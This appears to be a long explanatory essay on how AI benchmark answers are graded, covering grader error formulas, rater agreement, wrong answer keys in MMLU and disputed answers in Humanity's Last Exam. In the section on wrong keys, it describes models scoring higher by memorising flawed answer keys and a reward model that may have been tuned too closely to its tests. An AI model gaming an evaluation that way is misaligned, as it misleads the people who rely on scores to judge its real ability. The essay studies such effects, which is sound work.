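# What benchmark grading of AI answers measures: truth, answer-key match or rater agreement

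## How an AI answer comes to be marked correct

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a scoring method, that people use to compare AI models and track their progress. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to decide which methods work. Regulators have begun to use them too. Under the EU's AI Act, benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models pose systemic risks, according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

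A benchmark score of 85% means that a grader marked 85% of the model's answers correct, though most people will read it as "the model got 85% of the questions right". The grader may be a program that compares each answer with a stored one, a suite of software tests, another language model, or a person. How well those marks reflect whether the answers are right varies a great deal between benchmarks and depends on details that are rarely reported with the score.

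### From question to score

*Standard Scorers* gives a toy example of the whole process in the documentation for Inspect, evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute. Someone writes a quiz with one question, "What is the capital of France?", and stores the answer "Paris". This stored answer is the answer key, which researchers also call the reference answer, the gold answer or the ground truth. The software sends the question to a model, the model replies, and a grader decides whether the reply passes.

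Here the grader is a matching rule. By default, it checks whether the reply ends with "Paris", ignoring capitals and spaces. It therefore accepts "The capital of France is Paris" and the wrong answer "Lyon, not Paris", but rejects "Paris is the capital of France". A looser rule in the same toolkit accepts all three because it checks for "Paris" anywhere in the reply. A stricter rule rejects all three because it compares the whole reply with the key.

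Test builders usually tell the model to finish with a line such as "ANSWER: Paris", so that a program can extract whatever follows the colon. This prevents most of the obvious grading errors but introduces another, because a model that gives the right answer in the wrong format gets no credit.

When answers vary too much in form for string matching, evaluators often leave the comparison to a second language model, a model grader (usually called "LLM-as-a-judge" in the literature). In Inspect's template, the model grader receives a criterion from the same stored field as before, for instance that the answer should name Paris as the capital of France. The key is therefore still the standard, though a model now does the comparing. For longer work, evaluators may replace the key with a rubric, a written list of criteria that are each worth points.

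The scores are then averaged, which requires deciding which answers to count. Inspect's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four answers: one correct, one incorrect, one on which the scoring code crashes, and one for which the model grader returns text the software cannot read as a verdict. The reported accuracy is 0.5, because only the first two answers count. If the crash had happened earlier, while the tested model was still working, and the evaluator had chosen to grade the unfinished attempt as incorrect, the accuracy would be one third. Unreadable output from the tested model, unlike unreadable output from the grader, counts as a wrong answer. A blank reply or a refusal scores zero by default, the same as a confident error. These conventions are reasonable, but another evaluator could adopt different ones and publish a different percentage from the same replies.

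Errors can occur at any step in grading. Researchers at Stanford sort them into ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and grading faults, such as a program that accepts "4" but rejects "$4.00". They also examined the first 100 items of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, as scored by a public leaderboard called HELM. About 30 of the items were invalid. Grading faults accounted for 93.3% of those, and ambiguous questions and wrong keys for 3.3% each. These figures come from one leaderboard's grading of short numerical answers, and I would not expect the same proportions in, say, law or medicine.

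### What a mark can mean

A mark of "correct" can mean that the answer is true, that it matches the answer key, or that raters approve of it. For a question like "What is the capital of France?", all three coincide, so there is no need to distinguish them.

Suppose an item written in 2021 asks for the name of Kazakhstan's capital, and its key is "Nur-Sultan", the city's name at the time. In 2022 Kazakhstan restored the city's earlier name, Astana. An evaluator runs the old item today and also shows the answers to a panel of lay raters who have no time to look anything up. Most of them think of Almaty, the country's largest city and its capital until 1997.

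| Answer | True today | Matches the key | Panel approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astana | yes | no | no |
| Nur-Sultan | no | yes | no |
| Almaty | no | no | yes |

One of the three answers is correct whether they are judged by the facts, the answer key or the panel of raters, but each standard makes a different answer correct.

The panel is invented, but real answer keys do go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) makes a similar comparison on real benchmarks. It selects questions whose answers change over time, retrieves the current answer from Wikipedia and the web, and compares it with the stored label and the model's reply. The "current answer" is itself the output of a search pipeline built on language models. Annotators checked 105 samples by hand to see whether the retrieved answers reflected the evidence the search had found, which is a sensible check but still uses agreement with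 that evidence as a proxy for truth.

The field's vocabulary tends to hide the difference between a true answer and one marked correct. In the definitions that Eriksson and colleagues collect, "ground truth" means the output that the benchmark's makers want. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's "true accuracy" as the share of its responses that humans judge correct, and assumes that the humans either agree or have a procedure for settling disagreements. This is fine as a working definition, but it makes "Almaty" an accurate answer if the judges are the panel above.

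How well a standard tracks the truth also depends on the subject. If a question has one short, settled answer and a competent person has checked the key, as with much of school arithmetic, matching the key is nearly the same as being right. ThaiExam is a benchmark that draws on Thai school and professional examinations. A native speaker who reviewed it for the Stanford team found reasoning questions that depended on cultural norms and had no single correct answer, so the key could only reflect somebody's judgement. The reviewer also found scanning errors, such as the Thai numeral for seven turned into a three, which changed the question so that the key no longer fitted it. Better proofreading would fix the numerals but not the questions about norms, and an average over the whole benchmark mixes both kinds with sound items.

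Ease of grading also influences what evaluators test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, warns that automating grading can push evaluators towards abilities that a machine can score easily and away from the ones they care about. Its main remedy is to check automated marks against human judgement on a representative sample. This is probably the best check available where the human checkers have the expertise and time, but it directly measures agreement with those people.

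### How grader errors move a score

Suppose, for the moment, that one knew the truth about every answer. Two rates would then describe the grader. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of truly correct answers that it marks correct. Its false-pass rate, f, is the share of truly wrong answers that it marks correct anyway. Write a for the model's true accuracy. Marks of "correct" come either from true answers that pass or from false answers that slip through, so on average

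observed score = a·s + (1 − a)·f

A model with a = 0.90 gives 900 true answers out of 1,000. A fairly good grader, with s = 0.94 and f = 0.02, passes 846 of those and 2 of the 100 false answers. The model therefore scores 0.848, a little over five points below the 0.90 it would get from a perfect grader.

Grading errors make a score too low when true accuracy is above f / (f + 1 − s) and too high when it is below. For the grader just described, this crossover is at 0.25, so nearly any decent model scores below its true accuracy. Lee and colleagues use a more lenient grader as their example, with s = 0.90 and f = 0.30, which puts the crossover at 0.75. Under that grader, a model with a true accuracy of 0.50 scores 0.60, and a model at 0.90 scores 0.84. The weaker model gains because it gives many false answers, and the grader accepts more of those than it rejects of the true ones. The stronger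 model gives too few false answers to make up for its true answers that are marked wrong. The gap between the two models also shrinks from 40 points to 24, because these errors multiply any gap by s − f.

Grading errors leave the ranking of models unchanged if s and f are the same for every model, but can change it if they differ. Suppose the first model still has a true accuracy of 0.90 and a sensitivity of 0.94, while a rival has a true accuracy of only 0.88 but an s of 0.98 because its answers come in the format the grader expects. With f still at 0.02 for both, the rival scores 0.865 and the first model 0.848. The Stanford researchers report a much larger change on GSM8K, where DeepSeek-R1 moved from third from the bottom to second from the top after the flawed items were revised. They do not say how much of the change came from the grader and how much from the questions and keys, but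 the high share of grading faults in the first 100 items makes the grader the most likely cause.

The two rates, s and f, describe the whole grading procedure, including the answer key. If 5% of the keys are wrong and the matching is otherwise perfect, a model that gives only true answers scores 95%. Any model that scores higher must be giving some false answers that match the wrong keys. Because s and f are averages, they can look good overall even if the key is poor in one subject.

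Anyone who knows s and f can rearrange the formula to estimate a. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and both Lee and colleagues and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to model graders. But s and f are hard to obtain, because measuring them requires a sample of answers that somebody has already established to be correct or incorrect. Lee and colleagues use labels from human evaluators, so their correction estimates the share of answers those evaluators would have passed, which is the true share of correct answers only if the evaluators were right.

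### Agreement between graders

Often nobody has established the truth on any sample, and evaluators ask instead whether two graders agree. The raw percentage of agreement flatters the graders when most answers pass, since two people who both say "correct" nearly all the time will agree nearly all the time whether or not they read anything. Cohen's kappa, the usual remedy, subtracts the agreement that one would expect by chance:

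κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the chance level.

Suppose two raters mark the same 100 answers, each passes 90, and they agree on 90 of their verdicts. If each rater passed answers at random at that rate, they would both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the answers and both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Both raters pass 85 answers, both fail 5, and each fails another 5 that the other passed. Kappa is low because when one rater fails an answer, the other agrees only half the time, and the raters are presumably there to find faults.

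If each rater had passed 50 answers and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa 0.80. Kappa's dependence on the mix of verdicts is a well-known problem. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* plots kappa for raters at several assumed levels of accuracy and finds clear distortion in every scenario once one category makes up more than about 60% of cases. Strong models pass far more than 60% of the items on many benchmarks, so kappas from an easy test and a hard one are not directly comparable. A popular scale calls anything from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" agreement, but its cut-offs are based on its creators' opinion. Kappa is safer to interpret alongside the raw agreement and the share of answers that each rater passed.

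These agreement figures measure whether the grading gives the same result when repeated (reliability), not whether the result reflects what it is said to measure (validity). Disagreement limits how accurate the raters can be, but agreement doesn't show that they are accurate. When two raters give opposite verdicts on an answer, exactly one of them is wrong, so if they disagree on 10 of 100 answers, their average accuracy is at most 95%. On the other 90, they could both be right every time or both be wrong every time.

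Agreement between raters is evidence that a mark is correct to the extent that their mistakes are independent. If two specialists consult different sources and reach the same verdict, their agreement is good evidence. Two members of the Kazakhstan panel who both passed "Almaty" share the same out-of-date geography, so their agreement is not good evidence. A matching program is the extreme case because it reproduces every mark when run twice on the same answers. With the 2021 key, it fails "Astana" both times.

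### From marks to claims about ability

Even when a test marks every answer correctly, it can be unclear what the total score is evidence of. A developer might, for example, describe a model as good at reasoning because it correctly answers grade-school word problems. Psychologists call the link between such a score and such a claim construct validity. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how the makers of language-model benchmarks deal with it. They started with 46,114 articles from the 2018 to 2024 proceedings of six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, used keywords and a language model to narrow these to 522, and had 29 experts read them. The experts kept 445 benchmarks and recorded what each was meant to measure, which tasks it used, how those tasks were scored and what its makers claimed.

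Most of the benchmarks (81.3%) scored answers by exact match with an answer key, and 40.7% used no other metric. Model graders appeared in 17.1% and human ratings in 13.0%, nearly always alongside another metric. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the other papers get little help in telling a real lead from luck. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) gave some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was said to measure. Most (78.2%) defined the ability being tested, but the reviewers classed nearly half of those definitions as contested. The review uses GSM8K as a worked example. Bean and colleagues consider it generally valid as a test of grade-school maths but are more guarded about treating its scores as a measure of logical reasoning.

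I'd treat these percentages as rough. The sample stops in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies release without going through a conference, so it may well understate how common model graders are now. The coding also involved judgement. When second reviewers went over 46 of the papers, agreement between reviewers averaged 0.524 on a variant of kappa.

A later study suggests that the choice of grader affects how models rank. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and examined when two benchmarks rank the models alike. For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests), they tested whether a shared concept or a shared score format predicted similar rankings. Both did, but the coefficient for format was about twice as large (0.275 against 0.138). When they classified format only by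 whether a model did the grading, its coefficient rose to 0.526 and the effect of shared concept disappeared.

Model graders may impose their own taste, but the data allow other explanations. Benchmark makers did not vary concept and format independently, and model-graded tests ask for free responses, which may require different abilities from picking an option. A correlation between rankings also does not show which format comes closer to the truth. To separate the effect of the grader from that of the task, researchers would have to grade the same answers in more than one way.

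## MMLU: an answer key with mistakes in it

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from high school psychology to professional law. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published it in 2021, and it became one of the most widely quoted tests of language models. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) reports that students gathered the questions from freely available online sources, and traces many of them to textbooks, exam papers, course assignments and online quizzes. The answer key was therefore largely copied from other people's keys, and MMLU's makers documented the copying in little detail.

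Each item has four options, A to D, and its key is a single letter. In the set-up that *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes, a pattern-matching rule extracts the letter from the model's reply, and a reply with no recognisable letter counts as wrong. Comparing the extracted letter with the key takes no judgement, so the marking is highly reliable, but its validity depends almost entirely on the key.

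Users noticed problems early. *Broken Benchmark MMLU*, a post on the forum LessWrong, relayed a list of faults that the YouTube channel AI Explained had found, including questions missing crucial context and wrong answers in the key. One commenter replied that almost all datasets have label noise, the field's term for errors in the key. That is true, but the amount matters, and nobody had counted the errors systematically.

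### What the 2024 review found

Gema and colleagues counted the mistakes in a sample of MMLU. Fourteen experts reviewed 5,700 questions, 100 from each subject, and checked the original source where they could find it. The result is MMLU-Redux, a version of the test that records the experts' judgment of each question.

The experts sorted errors into five types. The question may be unclear, like an econometrics item that refers to "equation 16" without printing it. The options may be garbled, as in college chemistry, where part of a long question sometimes became option A and the real option D was lost. Some items have no correct option, and others have more than one. In one formal logic item, for example, the key marks (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and the equivalent F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as wrong. The key may also mark the wrong option as correct, as in a virology item where the keyed answer for the recommended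 way to prevent Ebola outbreaks is to send the American army to West Africa.

From this sample, Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain an error, or about 900 questions. The errors are heavily concentrated in certain subjects. In virology, 57% of the questions they analysed had an error; about a third had a wrong key, and roughly one in seven was unclear. Error rates were above 20% in logical fallacies and college chemistry, while most econometrics questions were sound. Many of the virology questions with wrong keys are quite simple, so they suspect that something went wrong when the students' material was converted from its source, usually a virology textbook.

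Whether an item is faulty is partly a matter of judgement. When three reviewers checked the same questions in five of the worst subjects, their agreement on whether an item had an error ranged from a kappa of 0.64 in human sexuality to 1.0 in formal logic. Kappa was 0.67 in virology, so the 57% error rate for that subject is less certain than it looks.

The errors greatly lowered virology scores. The ten leading models in the comparison scored between 0.55 and 0.60 on all the virology questions, and between 0.86 and 0.93 on the sound ones. Among those ten, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose from eighth place to a four-way tie for first when only the sound questions were counted. It had been 16th on a public leaderboard, but that ranked more than fifty models. Only 43 virology questions were sound, and the best of the ten models got three more of them right than the worst.

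Some score changes in the same comparison are too large for flawed questions to explain. GPT-4 scored 0.91 on all the human sexuality questions but 0.43 on the sound ones. Removing flawed questions could cause that drop only if at least 84% of the questions were flawed, a far higher share than in virology, the worst subject. Something else must have differed between the two sets of results, perhaps how the software collected or read the replies. The evidence that flawed questions lowered virology scores is much stronger than the evidence for any particular change in rank.

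### Twelve models against the key

Gema and colleagues also asked 2024 language models to find the flawed items, and the models did badly. The best combination of model and method scored 41.9 out of 100 on a measure that rewards finding errors and penalises false alarms.

In a preprint of 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder looked for MMLU questions on which every model they tested gave the same answer and that answer differed from the key. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they found 69 such questions after running 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 5,406 MMLU questions.

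Yue and Vance settled 63 of the 69 disputes, and the key was wrong in all 63. The models' shared answer was right in 61. One of the remaining two items had no fully correct option, and for the second the experts chose an option that neither the key nor the models had picked. Six disputes remain unresolved, but even if the key is right in all six, it was wrong in 91% of the disputes.

One item asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. The keyed answer is that both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, and basic national accounting supports them. GDP is consumption plus investment plus government spending plus exports minus imports. If a household spends $1,000 on the system, consumption and imports each rise by $1,000. Net exports therefore fall by $1,000, which offsets the rise in consumption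 and leaves GDP unchanged. The keyed answer leaves out the rise in consumption. This arithmetic is a better argument against the key than the models' agreement because anyone can check it.

MMLU-Redux had already identified 34 of the wrong keys, so a separate expert review supports those verdicts. The other 29 are new and rest on Yue and Vance's own judgement. There is some risk of bias, because reviewers who receive only disputed items know that all the models rejected the key. Mixing in undisputed items would reduce that risk.

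The method also misses most of the errors. The comparison included 85 keys that MMLU-Redux had already corrected, and the 12 models unanimously opposed only 34 (40%) of them. A single model that matches the wrong key, whether by luck, by memory or by making the same mistake, breaks unanimity. The 29 new errors and the 85 known ones make at least 114 wrong keys, about 2.1% of the questions. This is lower than the 6.49% partly because it leaves out items that are merely unclear.

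### Why agreement is evidence and not proof

When twelve models all choose the same option and the answer key lists a different one, usually either the key is wrong or the models share a mistake. Which is more likely depends on how common each kind of error is on that test.

Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, 200 of them with wrong keys, and the models unanimously give the right answer on 80 of those 200 (the same 40% catch rate as on MMLU). If they also agree on a wrong answer to 10 of the correctly keyed questions, the method flags 90 keys, and 89% of those are wrong. On a harder test, the models might agree on a wrong answer to 200 correctly keyed questions. The method would then flag 280 keys, of which only 29% are wrong. The method may work so well on MMLU in large part because most of MMLU is now easy for leading models.

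Shared mistakes are also much more common than they would be if models erred independently. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two models that judge the same false claims. If the models wrongly accept such claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

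If the two models have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are independent, both accept 0.5% of the false claims. If the second model errs only where the first one does, both accept 5%. Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.25 between the text outputs of their models. If the errors had the same correlation, both models would accept 2.1% of the false claims, about four times the share for independent errors.

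Yue and Vance took their models from three companies, but this may do little to prevent shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models and found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but lowered the share of false claims that both accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the models' verdicts from their internal activations, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. They also cite work from 2026 in which a panel of nine frontier model graders provided only about as much independent information as two votes. True-or-false claims differ from four-option questions, so I wouldn't apply these numbers directly to MMLU, but twelve models clearly provide less evidence than twelve independent judges would.

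Models that get a question wrong often choose the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that, on average, 87% of the models that missed a question picked the same wrong answer. A majority vote of 15 models scored 0.843, below the best single model's 0.905, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the items.

*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) measured how often unanimous answers to medical questions are wrong, using eight answers to each question, apparently from repeated runs of one model. The unanimous answers were wrong 13.4% of the time on MedQA, which draws on the US medical licensing exam, 22.3% on MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance-exam questions, and 79.0% on the much harder MedXpertQA. Agreement among eight runs of one model is weaker evidence than agreement among twelve different models, so these rates probably overstate the problem for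 a panel like Yue and Vance's. The steep rise with difficulty is more useful, and is a reason for caution in applying the method to harder exams such as Humanity's Last Exam.

An answer counts as wrong in these error rates if it differs from the key. Gema and colleagues cite earlier work that found labelling errors and ambiguous questions in MedQA, so some of the apparent shared errors may be errors in the key.

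How the models came to agree also matters. Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, had three model agents answer medical questions separately, read a joint report and then vote again. When the agents had agreed from the start, their unanimous final answers were right 81–94% of the time. When they had first split two to one and then converged, which mostly reflected the dissenter giving in, the figure was 58–63%.

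Agreement between models is still some evidence that an answer is correct. Strong models often disagree with each other, and *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that pairs of top models gave different answers to 16–38% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question. If all the models choose the same one of ten options, there is probably a reason other than chance, and often the reason is that the option is correct. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven MMLU-Pro questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same answer and that answer differed from the key. In six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

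The answer key can be right even when every model misses a question. In the same study, all 37 models missed 160 questions, and the key was right on most of them. The type of question also matters. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined the questions that every model failed in a popular set of questions about images. Human annotators disputed the official answer for 52% of those that asked for a number, but only 1% of the yes/no questions.

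Settling a dispute takes evidence from outside the models. In *Unanimously Wrong*, telling the model to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous answers. Showing it retrieved counter-evidence worked better, but overturned only 14.0–26.5% of the wrong answers, along with 3.3–5.5% of the right ones.

### Finding the bad items

Looking at which models match the answer key gives more information than checking only whether they all disagree with it. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, by the Stanford researchers who examined GSM8K, presents a method of this kind. It assumes that a model's average score is a good summary of its ability, which implies an expected range for various statistics on each question. On a sound question, for example, models with high overall scores should usually do better than models with low ones. The method flags questions outside the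 expected range, and an expert reviews them. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the flagged questions had a real problem.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, take a similar approach with a model that psychologists developed for human exams. It gives the probability that a test-taker matches the key on an item:

P(match) = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the item separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The floor c allows for guessing, and the ceiling d is the chance that an extremely able test-taker matches the key.

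A hard item with a correct key has a high ceiling, because a good enough model will answer it correctly. If the key is wrong, better models match it less often. Land and Bikel therefore fit each item twice, once with the ceiling, d, fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0, and flag the item if the second version fits better. They applied this method to the answers of 114 models on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, not including MMLU, and flagged 874 items. Among the 200 most suspicious items, 95% of those with a clear best answer had a wrong key.

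A much simpler rule, ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models gave an answer that differed from the key, did nearly as well, with 91.5% on the same measure. Counting differing answers among all 114 models gave 73.5%, so most of the benefit seems to come from using the strongest models. The full method also needs a large panel. Precision among its top 100 items fell from 98% with all 114 models to 71% with seven.

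These precision figures depend on verdicts from GPT-5.4, which weighed the arguments of several strong models, because nobody could review 20,000 items by hand. Land and Bikel checked the top flagged items themselves and found the verdicts mostly accurate, but GPT-5.4 could make the same mistakes as the panel. The statistics also can't distinguish a wrong key from a question that misleads only strong models, for instance when weak models guess at random and strong ones converge on a plausible wrong option, so Land and Bikel treat the flags as a list of items to review. The curve-fitting can't use items on which every model gives the same answer, so they set those aside and examined the unanimous failures separately. Yue and Vance's method picks out these unanimous failures, so the two methods complement each other.

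Errors can also spread from one benchmark to another. Gema and colleagues note that some of MMLU's errors remain in MMLU-Pro. JudgeBench, a test of model graders, takes its knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro, and Land and Bikel flagged 14 of the roughly 100 they analysed. They found that wrong answers in MMLU-Pro's key were one source of error in the benchmarks they audited.

Instead of flagging errors statistically, people can relabel the items, as in MMLU-Redux. This can catch errors that no pattern in the models' answers reveals, including many of the 51 that unanimous disagreement missed. But relabeling is slow, and 8,342 MMLU questions were still unreviewed after fourteen experts had finished.

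The "platinum" benchmarks of 2025 are fifteen existing benchmarks revised to remove wrong keys and ambiguous questions. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) describes how the revisers saved effort by concentrating on items where models disagreed or gave confident wrong answers. Frontier models of the time still failed some elementary maths word problems on the cleaned tests. This showed that some of the last few percent of failures, which are easy to dismiss as bad questions when the key is noisy, were real. As before, if every model matches a wrong key, the method does not flag the item.

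### What wrong keys do to a score

Errors in the answer key limit the score of a model that gives only true answers. If a third of the key is wrong, as in the virology sample, that model can score at most about 67%. The leading models' virology scores of 55% to 60% are therefore better than they look against a maximum of 100%.

A model can most dependably score above the cap by memorising the wrong keys. For example, a test might have 1,000 items, 20 of them with wrong keys. Model A can answer every item correctly, while Model B can answer slightly fewer but was trained on the answer key and reproduces 16 of its 20 mistakes.

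| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches on 980 sound items | 980 | 970 |
| Matches on 20 wrong keys | 0 | 16 |
| Score | 98.0% | 98.6% |
| Share of answers that are true | 100% | at most 97.4% |

Model B scores 0.6 points higher although it is at least 2.6 points less accurate. A 2% error rate in the answer key hardly matters when models score between 40% and 80%, but it can determine their ranking when they all score above 95%.

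There is some evidence that models memorise test material. Gema and colleagues found that some models scored at least as well on flawed items as on sound ones in professional law and formal logic, and they suggest memorisation as a possible reason. The inference is weak, because a flawed item may be unclear but still have the right key. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested for memorisation more directly by showing models only the answer options of medical questions and asking them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models could do this for about one question in four. Their accuracy did not drop much on the questions they could not reconstruct, so memorisation probably accounts for only a small part of their scores.

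A model that often agrees with wrong keys may have learned the benchmark rather than the subject, because knowing the subject would lead it to other answers. Land and Bikel used a method to flag keys as wrong, then measured how often reward models, which score other models' answers during training, agreed with those keys. One reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed 78% of the time on preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for its peers. It also ranked high on the leaderboard of one of those benchmarks. Its training data may have overlapped with the tests, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to them, but it is impossible to tell which from its answers alone.

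## Humanity's Last Exam: answers on which experts disagree

If no leading model's answer to an MMLU question matches the key, the key is probably wrong. On almost every question in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), leading models' answers did not match the key, because the exam's makers kept only such questions. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI released the exam in early 2025, when leading models were scoring above 90% on MMLU.

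The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe the exam's 2,500 public questions, which cover more than a hundred subjects, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions, biology and medicine 11%, and chemistry 7%. About a quarter are multiple choice, and the rest require a short exact answer. One question is how many paired tendons a certain small bone in hummingbirds supports. Few people could answer that from memory or check someone else's answer.

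### How a question got in

Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions. For each question, they supplied a keyed answer and a written rationale explaining why it was right. The organisers' software then tested the question on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A short-answer question could go forward only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question was allowed one correct model, in case of a lucky guess.

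The software logged more than 70,000 attempts. About 13,000 questions stumped the models and went to human reviewers with graduate degrees. In the first round, one to three reviewers helped the contributor improve each question. In the second, organisers and expert reviewers approved the best ones. They narrowed the pool to about 6,000 questions, and then to the 2,500 public questions plus a private set for detecting models that had learned the public one.

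Reviewers concentrated on whether a question was precise, closed-ended and hard, and did not have to establish that its answer was right. The instructions in the organisers' earlier preprint, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), excused first-round reviewers from fully verifying a rationale if doing so would take more than five minutes. This is understandable with thousands of specialised questions to review, but a research-level question whose answer can be verified in five minutes is probably not very hard. For the hardest questions, reviewers therefore largely had to trust the contributor's answer.

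Contributors also had a reason to care more about stumping the models than about checking their answers. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship of the paper to anyone whose question they accepted. A contributor whose answer was wrong could still receive both the money and co-authorship if nobody noticed the error.

OpenAI's o3-mini scores the exam by comparing each model's final answer with the key. It is instructed not to solve the problem or argue for any answer other than the keyed one, so it can't credit a true answer when the key is wrong.

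### Why the filter collects wrong keys

In this procedure, the software counts a model as failing a question whenever the model's answer differs from the key, and it can't detect whether the model or the key is wrong. A question with a correct key therefore passes the filter only if it is too hard for all the models, while an easy question can pass if its key is wrong, because models that answer it correctly are counted as failing.

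Suppose that 5% of the 70,000 submitted questions had wrong answer keys, and that all of these passed the filter, which kept only questions whose keys the models failed to match. These 3,500 questions would make up 27% of the 13,000 that passed, before any human review. Wrong keys would become more than five times as common because the filter would remove more than four-fifths of all submissions but none with wrong keys.

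The 5% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. The 70,000 attempts include revised versions of the same question, since a contributor could revise a question that the models had solved and try again. Some questions with wrong keys would also be rejected, because contributors and models sometimes make the same mistake.

| Assumptions | Wrong keys among the 13,000 |
|---|---|
| 5% of 70,000 wrong, all pass | 3,500 (27%) |
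| 2% of 70,000 wrong, all pass | 1,400 (11%) |
| 5% of 70,000 wrong, four-fifths of them pass | 2,800 (22%) |
| 5% of only 30,000 distinct questions wrong, all pass | 1,500 (12%) |

Under each of these assumptions, the share of wrong keys at least doubles. Repeated attempts could also introduce new errors. The organisers encouraged contributors to alter a question, for instance by adding answer choices, when a model had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. Each alteration could make the question ambiguous or the key wrong.

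The problem gets worse as models improve. In the first row of the table, 9,500 of the 66,500 questions with correct keys pass, or about one in seven. If stronger models had left only one in twenty of them unsolved, about 3,300 would have passed alongside the same 3,500 questions with wrong keys, so more than half of the surviving questions would have been faulty. A new exam built this way against today's models would need far more careful human checking than HLE received.

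Human review reduces the share of wrong answer keys only if reviewers reject wrong keys more often than correct ones. Before release, the organisers recruited students from leading US universities to solve a sample of 200 questions in full. They removed or revised questions elsewhere in the exam with faults like those found in the sample, then repeated the exercise on another 200. Organisers, contributors and auditors discussed each flagged question until they agreed. The organisers estimated from this that experts disagree with the key on 15.4% of the public questions. With a sample of 200, sampling error alone is about five percentage points either way.

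After release, the organisers paid members of the public to report errors. According to Scale AI's leaderboard page, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), this programme ended on 21 March 2025 and the organisers finalised the 2,500 questions on 3 April. They had removed correctly reported errors, as well as questions that a web search could easily answer. Model scores stayed about the same.

### Two disputed answers

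In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of the exam's chemistry and biology questions. Two of its examples show how much the disputes can differ.

The first question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The keyed answer is oganesson, element 118, which is in the same column of the periodic table as helium and neon. Researchers have made only a handful of atoms, and each lasts about a millisecond. The keyed answer is defensible if "noble gas" means any element in that column and "on Earth" includes a laboratory. But chemists expect oganesson to be a solid, and some think it is too reactive to count as noble. FutureHouse also found papers on the Earth's noble gases, including one from 2002, that leave out oganesson. Someone who takes the question to mean naturally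 occurring gases would probably answer radon.

The disagreement is over what the question means, so further research on oganesson would not settle it. The organisers' instructions called for an objectively correct answer with only one reading, and this question doesn't have one. The answers "radon" and "oganesson" may reflect different guesses about what the contributor meant rather than different levels of chemistry knowledge.

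The second question asks how long the contents of an ampule, a sealed glass container that holds one dose of a drug, may be used after it is opened in a sterile environment. The keyed answer is one hour, and the rationale cites chapter 797 of the United States Pharmacopeia, the American standard for preparing sterile drugs. FutureHouse reads the one-hour limit as covering single-dose vials but not ampules, which it says staff should use immediately, and an independent expert agreed. The auditors also found a slide from a California pharmacy meeting that could have misled the contributor, and they report that AI research tools reach "one hour" in much the same way.

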